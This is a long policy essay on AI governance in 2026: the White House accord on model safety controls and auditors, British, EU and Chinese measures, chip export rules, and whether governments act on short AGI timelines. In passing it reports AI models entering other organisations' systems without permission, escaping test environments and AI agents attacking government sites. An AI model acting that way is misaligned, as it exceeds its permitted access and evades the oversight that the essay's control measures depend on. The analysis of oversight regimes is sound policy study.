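Congress told officials to produce their own view of when AGI might come, though no accident had prompted it to. Lord Markham asked British ministers for the same thing in February, without success. But the committee is only weak evidence of belief, since it requires little more than some senior officers' time. Its duties also include finding military uses for advanced AI, so a government that simply wanted to win a race would have created it too. Thirteen months is also a long time to wait for a forecast, given that the AI Futures Project changed its own dates at least twice while the committee's report was pending.

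Federal rules for AI companies were looser in 2026 than in 2024. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). CGTN's June report covered a new executive order on government access to powerful models. The new order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, which companies could choose to join.

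The main American measure of the year was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" here again means any AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

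1. Internal controls watch what models can do and how they behave during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from getting into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

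This resembles the way large companies control their accounts. The big difference is that the law requires a listed company to have its accounts audited, to standards the company does not write, and a bad auditor can lose its licence. Under the accord, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and the findings go to the company's own board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves.

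The signatories disagreed from the start about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as finished. The accord states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. This commits nobody to anything, but it would make it awkward for the six companies to argue later that such a law was unworkable.

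Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force to continue the work, following a meeting with the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, were to head it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it can't compel a company to hand over a model or a document, although its members run agencies with strong powers of their own.

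The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on about 12 February 2027. At its first official meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The request to study whether people can control the models is notable because the president had called the fear of AI a hoax a month before. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

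The accord originally had no dates, but the Force and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold the first review by its board committee.

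The dates are specific and soon enough to check, but the commitments are modest. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive no findings in 2027 and still have kept that promise. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies also face no penalty for missing a date, that there is no date by which the controls must be fully working, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the controls are supposed to monitor a model's behaviour.

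Auditors have complained about the arrangement. The headline on *Schellman CEO* (2026), by Avani Desai, who runs an audit firm, calls the lack of rules for assessors a "giant loophole". Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by someone from another audit firm, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms would gain from rules that favoured established assessors, but they are right about the incentive, because a company that can choose any auditor has some reason to choose a lenient one.

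On the same day, the Justice Department published guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI, including their controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance may have more force than the accord. American prosecutors consider such programmes when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, so the guidance gives company lawyers a reason to spend money on controls, which the accord does not. But it matters only to a company suspected of breaking a law, and no federal law forbids training a model that its makers cannot control.

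US states have gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The United Kingdom

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto promise of binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but it has not passed them. When Peter Kyle left the technology department in September 2025, the government had repeated the promise in a King's Speech and at London Tech Week but had not even published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Kyle had warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". AISI had no statutory powers, so it relied on companies agreeing to give it access.

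The law did not go ahead, despite public support for regulating AI. In YouGov polling cited by City AM, nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator, and 90% wanted companies to get approval before training a frontier model.

Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, tried a more drastic approach on 8 September 2026, when he introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill that would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill and to seek an international agreement through the G20. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher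 make a short speech for a new law, and such bills rarely get far without ministers' help. The second reading was set for 13 November.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supplies and data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model.

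Lawyers disagreed with him. John Buyers of the firm CMS told Tech Policy Press that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those that copy without permission usually risk a civil claim from the owners, not a criminal charge. Such claims are largely untested in court. In the closest case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of an image generator because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

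The argument about infrastructure is weaker still, because the government is trying to get more data centres built. About a fortnight after Narayan defended the lack of data centres as a safeguard, he described Britain as crossing into the age of superintelligence, and by the end of October Healey was offering data centres priority connections to the grid. If nobody could build superintelligence in Britain anyway, a ban would also have done the country very little harm. The government's better argument, which Narayan did not make in that defence, is that a ban would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but not its American rivals.

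Narayan told Fortune that same week that warnings from people inside the laboratories deserved to be taken seriously and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". But he was "much more focused on risks today", such as cyberattacks, and thought the argument for an existential threat required "significant and severe" logical loops (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). On this evidence, he refused the ban partly because he doubted the danger it was meant to prevent, which is a respectable reason and a more convincing one than copyright. Two weeks later, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", without naming a law.

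Burnham's evidence to MPs on 30 November came with several measures. The prime minister is to chair a new AI Cabinet Committee, with the double task of making the most of AI and managing it safely. This is a better sign than most announcements, because it uses up the prime minister's time, though that depends on how often the committee meets. He also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office gives it four guardrails:

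- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could write the second and third guardrails into law next year, but the fourth is only a hope. The first is an unsolved research problem, as AISI's directors had just warned Burnham, so no country could meet it by signing a document.

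The Compact also needs countries that may not want it. The G20 works by consensus, and according to Ahmed, the White House has reportedly told G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global rules. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubts that Burnham will keep to his timetable, judging by his first four months in office.

The firmest British measure concerns ordinary cyber security. Burnham spoke soon after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigations were continuing. He ordered an inquiry into the cause, a review of the lessons for other departments and a rapid check of every department's defences. He also promised a national cyber plan for 9 December. Narayan advised people to open a second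 bank account "to add a bit of resilience".

Ministers also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would cover data centres and suppliers of essential services such as water, energy and health care, and would make them report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines. The bill does not cover government services, and an amendment that ministers plan to add would only commit them to review whether it should. As it stands, the bill would not apply to the department whose case Burnham cited to show why the bill mattered.

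### The European Union

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the strongest law on frontier AI in force in the West. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, mainly to deal with harms from particular uses of AI, such as biased recruitment software. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and much of the debate then moved to general-purpose models. Legislators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first bans applied from February 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models only in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law.

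Those duties are heavier for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines for failing to do so can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. An unforeseen product launch prompted much of this part of the law, but the drafters also covered dangers that nobody had yet seen. The preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks.

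The Act's rules for high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would delay them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Six months earlier, Commission President von der Leyen had told budget officials that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and the frontier-model duties kept their dates, so the delay is less inconsistent with her forecast than it seems. But if the Commission believed that forecast, it was proposing to bring in the rules for AI in hiring and lending after AI had approached human reasoning.

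In December 2025, researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations concluded in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) that Europe was not adequately prepared for AGI. They thought AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. They reviewed about 300 sources and assessed whether European governments could follow progress in frontier AI, how strong Europe's position was in the AI industry, and whether its policies were coherent and properly funded.

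Europe did badly in three areas. Its governments knew little about progress in frontier AI. The EU's strategies were more ambitious than before, but not as coordinated as AGI would require. European companies trailed the leading models by six to twelve months, and Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing. Negele and colleagues recommended that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen commission an official report on preparing for AGI.

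The verdict criticises both Europe's industrial strength and its ability to control a dangerous model. Building many more data centres would improve only the first. For readers worried mainly about control, the finding on awareness matters more, because officials who can't follow what the laboratories are doing won't know when to use the powers the Act gives them. The review relied mainly on publications in English, so it may have missed preparations that national ministries described only in French, German or Polish.

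### China

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026). The promise to speed up legislation is not binding and has no date, and it is too early to know whether the law will deal with loss of control or mainly with fraud, copyright and public order. The *Qiushi* essay about models escaping human constraints appeared in the same month, which suggests that senior officials were at least thinking about the subject.

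The promise is more credible than a similar one would be in Britain, because China has regulated AI quickly before. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, and they bind companies that offer such services to the public. Those rules were largely meant to control the content chatbots produce, which the party had reason to do without any forecast about AI.

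### International agreements

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Any such framework would need the member states' agreement.

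The earlier New Delhi Declaration had far more powerful signatories. The United States, the EU, Britain, China, Iran and Russia all signed it in February, MeriTalk reported. It too is non-binding, and "secure and trusted AI" is only one of its seven pillars, alongside subjects such as economic growth and access to computing. Diplomats seem able to get either the countries that matter most or some specific commitments, but so far not both in one document.

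### The sequence in 2026

Many AI incidents occurred in the second half of the year. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again from 20 September to 1 October after safety failures. Mascellino writes that Anthropic reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed an incident. Breese lists reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November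 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Trigger or response |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | News of Meta's incident | Trigger |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause | Trigger |
| 8–11 September | Sobel's bill, then the letter from MPs and peers | Response by backbenchers; the government refuses |
| 20 September | OpenAI's second pause begins | Trigger |
| 21 September | Twenty countries' joint appeal | Response |
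| 29 September | White House Accord | Response |
| September to November | Rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks | Trigger |
| 4–15 October | Super Intelligence Force named, then given its charter | Response |
| 3 November | China promises faster legislation | Response |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Response |
| 23 November | Guterres asks for a framework within a year | Response |
| Shortly before 30 November | Attack on DWP; AISI's letter to Burnham | Triggers |
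| 30 November | Cabinet committee, cyber reviews, Manchester Compact | Response |
| 3 December | Dates for auditors and controls; Justice Department guidance | Response |

### Does the timing show the cause?

In this chronology, governments seem to have spent the year reacting to accidents, partly because incidents were so frequent that almost any measure would have followed one. Five incidents became public on about 6 August (Meta's), 18 August (OpenAI's first pause), 10 September (another of Anthropic's), 20 September (OpenAI's second pause) and 1 October (the attempt on a Canadian government site). Of the 71 days from 6 August to 15 October, 63 fall within two weeks after one of these incidents became public. A government that chose its announcement dates at random from that period would have seemed to be responding to an incident 89% of the time.

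Some of the apparent responses had also begun earlier. Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, a year before the attack on DWP, so the attack can explain only the new amendment and perhaps more urgency. Burnham had told his party conference in September that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and develop a global code. The Manchester Compact therefore predates both the attack and AISI's letter, though its name and guardrails are new.

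A measure's wording is better evidence of what prompted it than its date. In the White House Accord, the companies promise that their models will not hack into technical systems in unintended ways. This matches the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had just disclosed, so those incidents very likely influenced the clause. The accord also covers biological and chemical risks, where no comparable accident had occurred, so the drafters were drawing on warnings as well. The cause is also clear in DWP's case, since Burnham ordered the reviews because of the attack and said so.

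How an incident leads to a government measure remains uncertain, because three explanations fit the same sequence of dates. The incident may change what officials believe. A minister who thought loss of control was science fiction might reasonably reconsider after a model breaks out of its test environment, since the incident is evidence about the forecast. Or, without changing what officials believe, it may give those who were already worried a reason to act that colleagues and newspapers will accept. Or it may simply embarrass a government into announcing something.

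One way to distinguish these measures is by whether they address a past danger or a future one. The reviews after the DWP attack would help prevent a repeat, and would be worth doing even if AI never improved again. AISI's work on international standards and the Force's request for a study of model control make sense only if officials expect more capable systems. By this test, the autumn's incidents led officials in at least London and Washington to prepare for future AI as well as fix existing weaknesses. But studies and standards require little commitment, and neither government has yet restricted what a company may train.

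Trump's case is the hardest to interpret. He called the danger a hoax on 14 September, and fifteen days later he hosted the signing of a safety accord. Incidents had continued in between, but several heads of AI companies had also publicly supported a slowdown that month, and the congressional elections were seven weeks away when he made the remark. A voluntary accord let him respond to all these pressures without slowing anyone down, so it is not good evidence that he had changed his mind.

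### Real movement, or mostly promises?

The first argument that this progress is real is its speed. Six rival companies signed a page of principles and within 65 days had accepted dates for carrying them out. In the same autumn, Britain's prime minister took personal charge of AI policy, and the EU had just gained the power to fine frontier developers. Voluntary arrangements can also become binding. AISI has done all its testing under voluntary arrangements, with no legal power to see any model. Once each of the six companies has a safety team, an auditor and a board committee, a later law could require them to keep those arrangements and send the results to a regulator. The EU's experience suggests that a legislature would take longer if it tried to create everything at once.

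The counterargument is that few of these measures would stop a company that had decided to take a risk. None of the new American or British measures of 2026 gives officials the power to halt a training run or block a model's release. The Pentagon's committee is legally required to report but has no authority over the companies. Britain's cyber bill, when it passes, will bind operators of data centres and water systems but not the developers of AI models. Of the measures described here, only the EU's Act and California's law put duties on frontier developers because their models might become dangerous, and California's law mainly requires disclosure.

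The important terms are also vague. The signatories of the Paris Call decide for themselves when testing is "appropriate", and the six companies in the accord do not yet know which areas are "critical". Vague terms let rivals sign an agreement before they settle their disagreements, but they also let a company violate its intent without anyone being able to prove it.

Whether the measures are late depends on which forecast is right. Leaders would approve the Manchester Compact at Burnham's G20 summit in November 2027. Guterres's year ends the same month, and the EU's high-risk rules would follow in December under the Commission's proposal. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, the main international agreements will be finished after the event they are meant to govern, and governments will have to rely on whatever the six companies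 put in place by January. If the expert panel's median of 2050 is closer, an agreement in late 2027 would be more than twenty years early, and two or three more years of negotiation would do no harm. Burnham has told MPs that the world cannot wait for the November summit, which suggests he is at least worried about the shorter forecast. He has not said what Britain would do alone if the G20 failed to agree.

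Both sides of this argument can be checked in mid-February 2027. By then, the six companies should have named their auditors, written their internal standards and held their board reviews. Congress should have the Pentagon's assessment of when AGI might arrive, and the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days will have ended. A company that missed a date would face no penalty, so the administration's response would show whether "morally binding" has any practical effect.

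## Is speeding AI up a way of acting on short timelines?

Several governments are trying to speed AI up, and their defenders can argue that this is how a government acts on a belief in short timelines. If the first country to build AGI will gain a permanent lead, then the recent chip controls, data centres and military projects are the response that critics say is missing.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, made a full version of this argument in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025). He said America had perhaps a thousand days left, which would run to early 2028. He described two races, one with China for economic and military supremacy and the other humanity's race to keep control of its creations. To win the first "without triggering disaster in the second", he called for export controls, faster military use of AI and more power plants, but also for classified testing, emergency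 plans and an AGI treaty with China.

### Chips for China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The aim is to limit the computing power Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Chip controls make the most sense on a short timeline. They hold back a rival such as China at once, but they also push it to build its own chip industry, which could leave it less vulnerable in fifteen or twenty years. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 can ignore that drawback, unlike someone who expects it in 2050. The opposite policy is to sell China good chips but not the best ones, so that its companies keep relying on American suppliers. That takes years to work, so it suits a longer timeline.

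The US government has both introduced and relaxed export controls. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The rule also put export controls on the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it that May, after protests from industry and allies. In November 2025 the administration suspended another export rule, on the affiliates of restricted companies, for a year. In exchange, China suspended its new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Two months later, the British technology secretary said in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (2026) that semiconductors had "literally become bargaining chips".

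The largest concession came in January 2026. Until then, American officials refused by default to license exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review. Exporters must show that no American customer will wait longer as a result, and they may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as they ship to American customers. A government racing China would want these conditions, but one that expected the race to end in 2028 would probably not allow the sales at all.

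The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In July a commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived in China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, before it stopped shipping them without saying why.

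China's own conduct is also hard to reconcile with a belief in short timelines. In November about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. A government that expected AGI within two years would find it very hard to refuse that much computing power for the sake of its chip industry in the 2030s. But Beijing may have had other reasons, such as fear of hidden features in the chips, and Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad.

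The rule of 19 November 2026 restricts that renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Several large Chinese internet companies had each recently obtained about 10,000 H200s, 13 times that number. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

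This is the best recent evidence that Washington is racing, but officials were slow to act. The bureau had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. In May 2025, Beall had asked the government to close the gap, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill to do so.

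The bureau released the rule days after Huang resigned. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US Justice Department is investigating over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Lawyers had been expecting such a rule for some time, so the scandal probably influenced its timing more than its contents.

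The government gave a narrow reason for the rule. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the existing controls, and it mentioned no forecast of AGI. As he was leaving for Asia to meet Xi, President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If the administration had thought the next two years would decide the contest, it would probably have worried less about the trade truce.

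### Power stations and armies

Electricity now limits how fast American companies can expand. In October 2025 the US Energy Department told the federal energy regulator to start writing rules to connect large users to the grid faster, according to Law360's *For Data Centers, Both Hyperscale And Edge Are Key In 2026*. The think tank IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* argues that computing power increasingly limits frontier research, and that access to electricity increasingly limits computing power. If transformative AI is three years away, a two-year wait for a grid connection could lose the race. But any government that wants investment has reason to shorten the wait, including for other large users such as steelworks.

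Governments have spent heavily on AI without today's forecasts. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly to gain new military capabilities and partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, cites the programme as a warning because it failed even by its own standards. The programme also shows that fear of a rival can be enough to start a race, even without such forecasts.

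Military adoption is even weaker evidence that officials believe in short timelines. The Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, in 2017, when few officials were discussing AGI. Armed forces buy a system because it works better than the one they have. Beall wanted the Pentagon to become "twice as lethal at half the cost", an aim that a general with no view on AI timelines could share.

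### Britain's race

In January 2026 Kendall said at Bloomberg that Britain was "in a race for the future" and would keep its "foot firmly on the accelerator". She also came close to giving a timeline when she predicted "an Industrial Revolution in a decade", which is almost the definition of transformative AI. But the OBR's forecast for the decade doesn't include change on that scale.

The race Kendall described was to adopt AI, not to build AGI. She said Britain should try to become the fastest G7 country to put AI to use, and should not try to outrun the United States or China in building the most or the biggest data centres. She argued that the countries that gained most from earlier technologies were those that used them most widely, and not only those that invented them. This policy is sensible if AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, but it would matter much less if one American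 laboratory had a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

The spending she listed would also make sense in a longer contest. It included up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £1 billion for computing that researchers and start-ups can use for free. She compared her approach of backing likely winners to lottery funding for Olympic sport, which helped Britain go from one gold medal in 1996 to 29 sixteen years later, in 2012.

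### Belief as an excuse

The AI Now Institute agrees that talk of AGI drives policy, but thinks the effect is harmful. In 2025 it argued that the promise of AGI makes the industry's course look inevitable, because if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. In its view, this gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI affects their citizens. It describes the American government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's "chief enabler", through investment, executive power and decisions not to regulate.

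The argument depends on how much AGI is supposed to do. If it will solve the hardest problems, building it comes before everything else, including work on those problems. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed data centres' harm to the climate by arguing that AGI had the best chance of fixing the climate. AI Now thinks warnings about extinction have a similar effect, because they make flawed products sound all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China, which leads to tighter export controls. Nurses, parents and other people who know how AI works out in practice lose influence to technologists.

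This account explains why a government might warn about superintelligence and neglect biased or unsafe products already on sale, but governments have not consistently neglected them. The EU and China wrote rules on present harms first, and Kendall said she had demanded that X disable its chatbot's ability to create non-consensual sexualised deepfakes. Governments also regulate lightly some profitable industries that do not promise anything like AGI. To show that AGI is the excuse, AI Now would need cases in which officials dropped a rule because they expected AGI, but its examples mostly come from executives and commentators.

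Eryk Salvaggio made a related criticism in the March 2025 Tech Policy Press article, arguing that policymakers act as if AGI were imminent when most researchers think otherwise. He warns that they don't share a definition of AGI. In the interview about the Biden White House, Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan went through several definitions. The last was systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which Salvaggio thought would cover a pocket calculator. He also describes "generality debt", which builds up when people put off difficult decisions, such as those on climate, in the hope that a future AI will make them. He would prefer research with specific goals that outsiders can check.

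### What the researchers were asked

Salvaggio's evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Salvaggio reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey (AAAI, 2025) had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

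That question was about method, not timing. A researcher could think that scaling alone would fail and still expect new ideas to produce AGI by 2030, or think that scaling would work but not until 2060. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about, and only about 55% chose reasoning, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

The article's title was still correct, and the much larger AI Impacts survey, which asked researchers for dates, was better evidence for it. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but they also gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027. A government that prepared for that possibility would not have been contradicting them.

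AI has advanced far more since then than most of those researchers expected. In the AAAI survey, 62% of respondents thought that symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules of logic, would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Systems built mainly on language models have since solved hundreds of important mathematical problems. This does not prove the 76% wrong, because developers have changed their training methods as well as scaling up, and there is no consensus that AGI exists.

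Expert opinion has moved less. In spring 2026, most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still rejected the idea that AGI was imminent, though they answered before the autumn's mathematical results. The panel expects AI to matter a great deal even without AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that its median expert had earlier predicted that AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Someone who believed only that would still have good reason to pay for supercomputers.

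Some scholars study how the promise of AGI persuades people, whether or not it is true. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, defines "deep hype" as the promise of a transformed civilisation at some undefined date, which nobody can check in the present. Deep hype can outlast the disappointments that end ordinary hype because its supporters can always reinterpret a vague goal, which the maker of a narrow product such as a new insulin cannot do. Meanwhile, it attracts investment and makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the proper guardians of the future.

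The theory fits the European Commission's forecast, for which the Commission mostly cited company heads. But Belsunces Gonçalves analyses what AI leaders say, and does not measure whether officials changed a policy because of it. Some of the promises can now be checked, and company heads' recent forecasts have held up fairly well. An official who came to expect AGI because of a sales pitch may also hold that belief as firmly as anyone else, so where a belief came from does not show whether the official acts on it.

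### What only a believer would add

Ordinary industrial policy also explains subsidies and chip controls, so they can't settle whether a government is acting on short timelines. A better test is whether it takes measures it would have little reason to take unless it expected very powerful AI soon. Beall's proposals are a useful guide to such measures, since he was describing what his own beliefs required.

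| Measure | Why a believer would want it | What governments have done |
|---|---|---|
| Strict security for model weights | A thief who copies the weights has the model | EU law requires protection against theft; the US has dropped its export control on weights |
| Emergency plans for loss of control | There may be no time to improvise | Britain has funded a unit for rogue agents; the Pentagon's AGI committee has yet to report |
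| Plans for mass job loss | Retraining fails if AI can do the new jobs too | Britain has a Future of Work Unit and money for research |
| Talks with rivals about limits | Neither side can safely slow down alone | The US and China signed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration |

The best test of whether a government is racing is whether it protects model weights. A racing government might neglect displaced workers because it expects the gains from winning to make up for their losses, but it would have to stop a rival from copying the winning model. The rule that restricted remote computing in November 2026 also formally removed the Diffusion Rule's export control on weights. This changed little in practice, because officials had not enforced the control and it would not have made laboratories secure their weights. Still, the administration gave up a legal power over models while tightening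 its control over chips, and even a government that cared only about competing with China had reason to keep that power.

Emergency plans are harder to check, because governments keep many of them secret. In October, Britain was only starting on a plan for incidents involving AI agents. The Pentagon may have unpublished plans.

The British government is preparing for AI to affect jobs, but it assumes the disruption will be ordinary. Kendall set up the Future of Work Unit to study the labour market and coordinate help from several departments, with employers and trade unions on its advisory panel. She also wanted to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. She told her audience that some jobs would go and others would replace them, as "is always the case" with new technologies. Someone who expected AGI in the 2030s would plan for the possibility that this time new jobs would not replace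 the lost ones.

Rivals do hold talks. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump left for Asia in November 2026, he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year, but reports of the trip concerned trade and chips. The two may have discussed AI in private, but neither has publicly proposed the treaty on AGI that Beall thought necessary.

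The earlier arithmetic on inaction also applies to racing. Suppose that 90% of governments that expect AGI soon would subsidise computing and restrict chip exports, and that 80% of other governments would too. Seeing a government do both raises the probability that it expects AGI soon only from 50% to 53%. Suppose also that 60% of governments that expect AGI soon would impose strict security on model weights, but only 10% of the others would. If the same government does not impose it, the probability falls from 53% to 33%. These percentages are invented, but with any similar ones, the missing security is stronger evidence than the subsidies and export restrictions.

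### What belief explains

The original American chip controls are the strongest candidate for a policy motivated by belief in short timelines. The US government imposed them before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, and Buchanan later defended them because they gained time. Someone with a short timeline would reason this way, but rivalry with China would have been reason enough for the controls.

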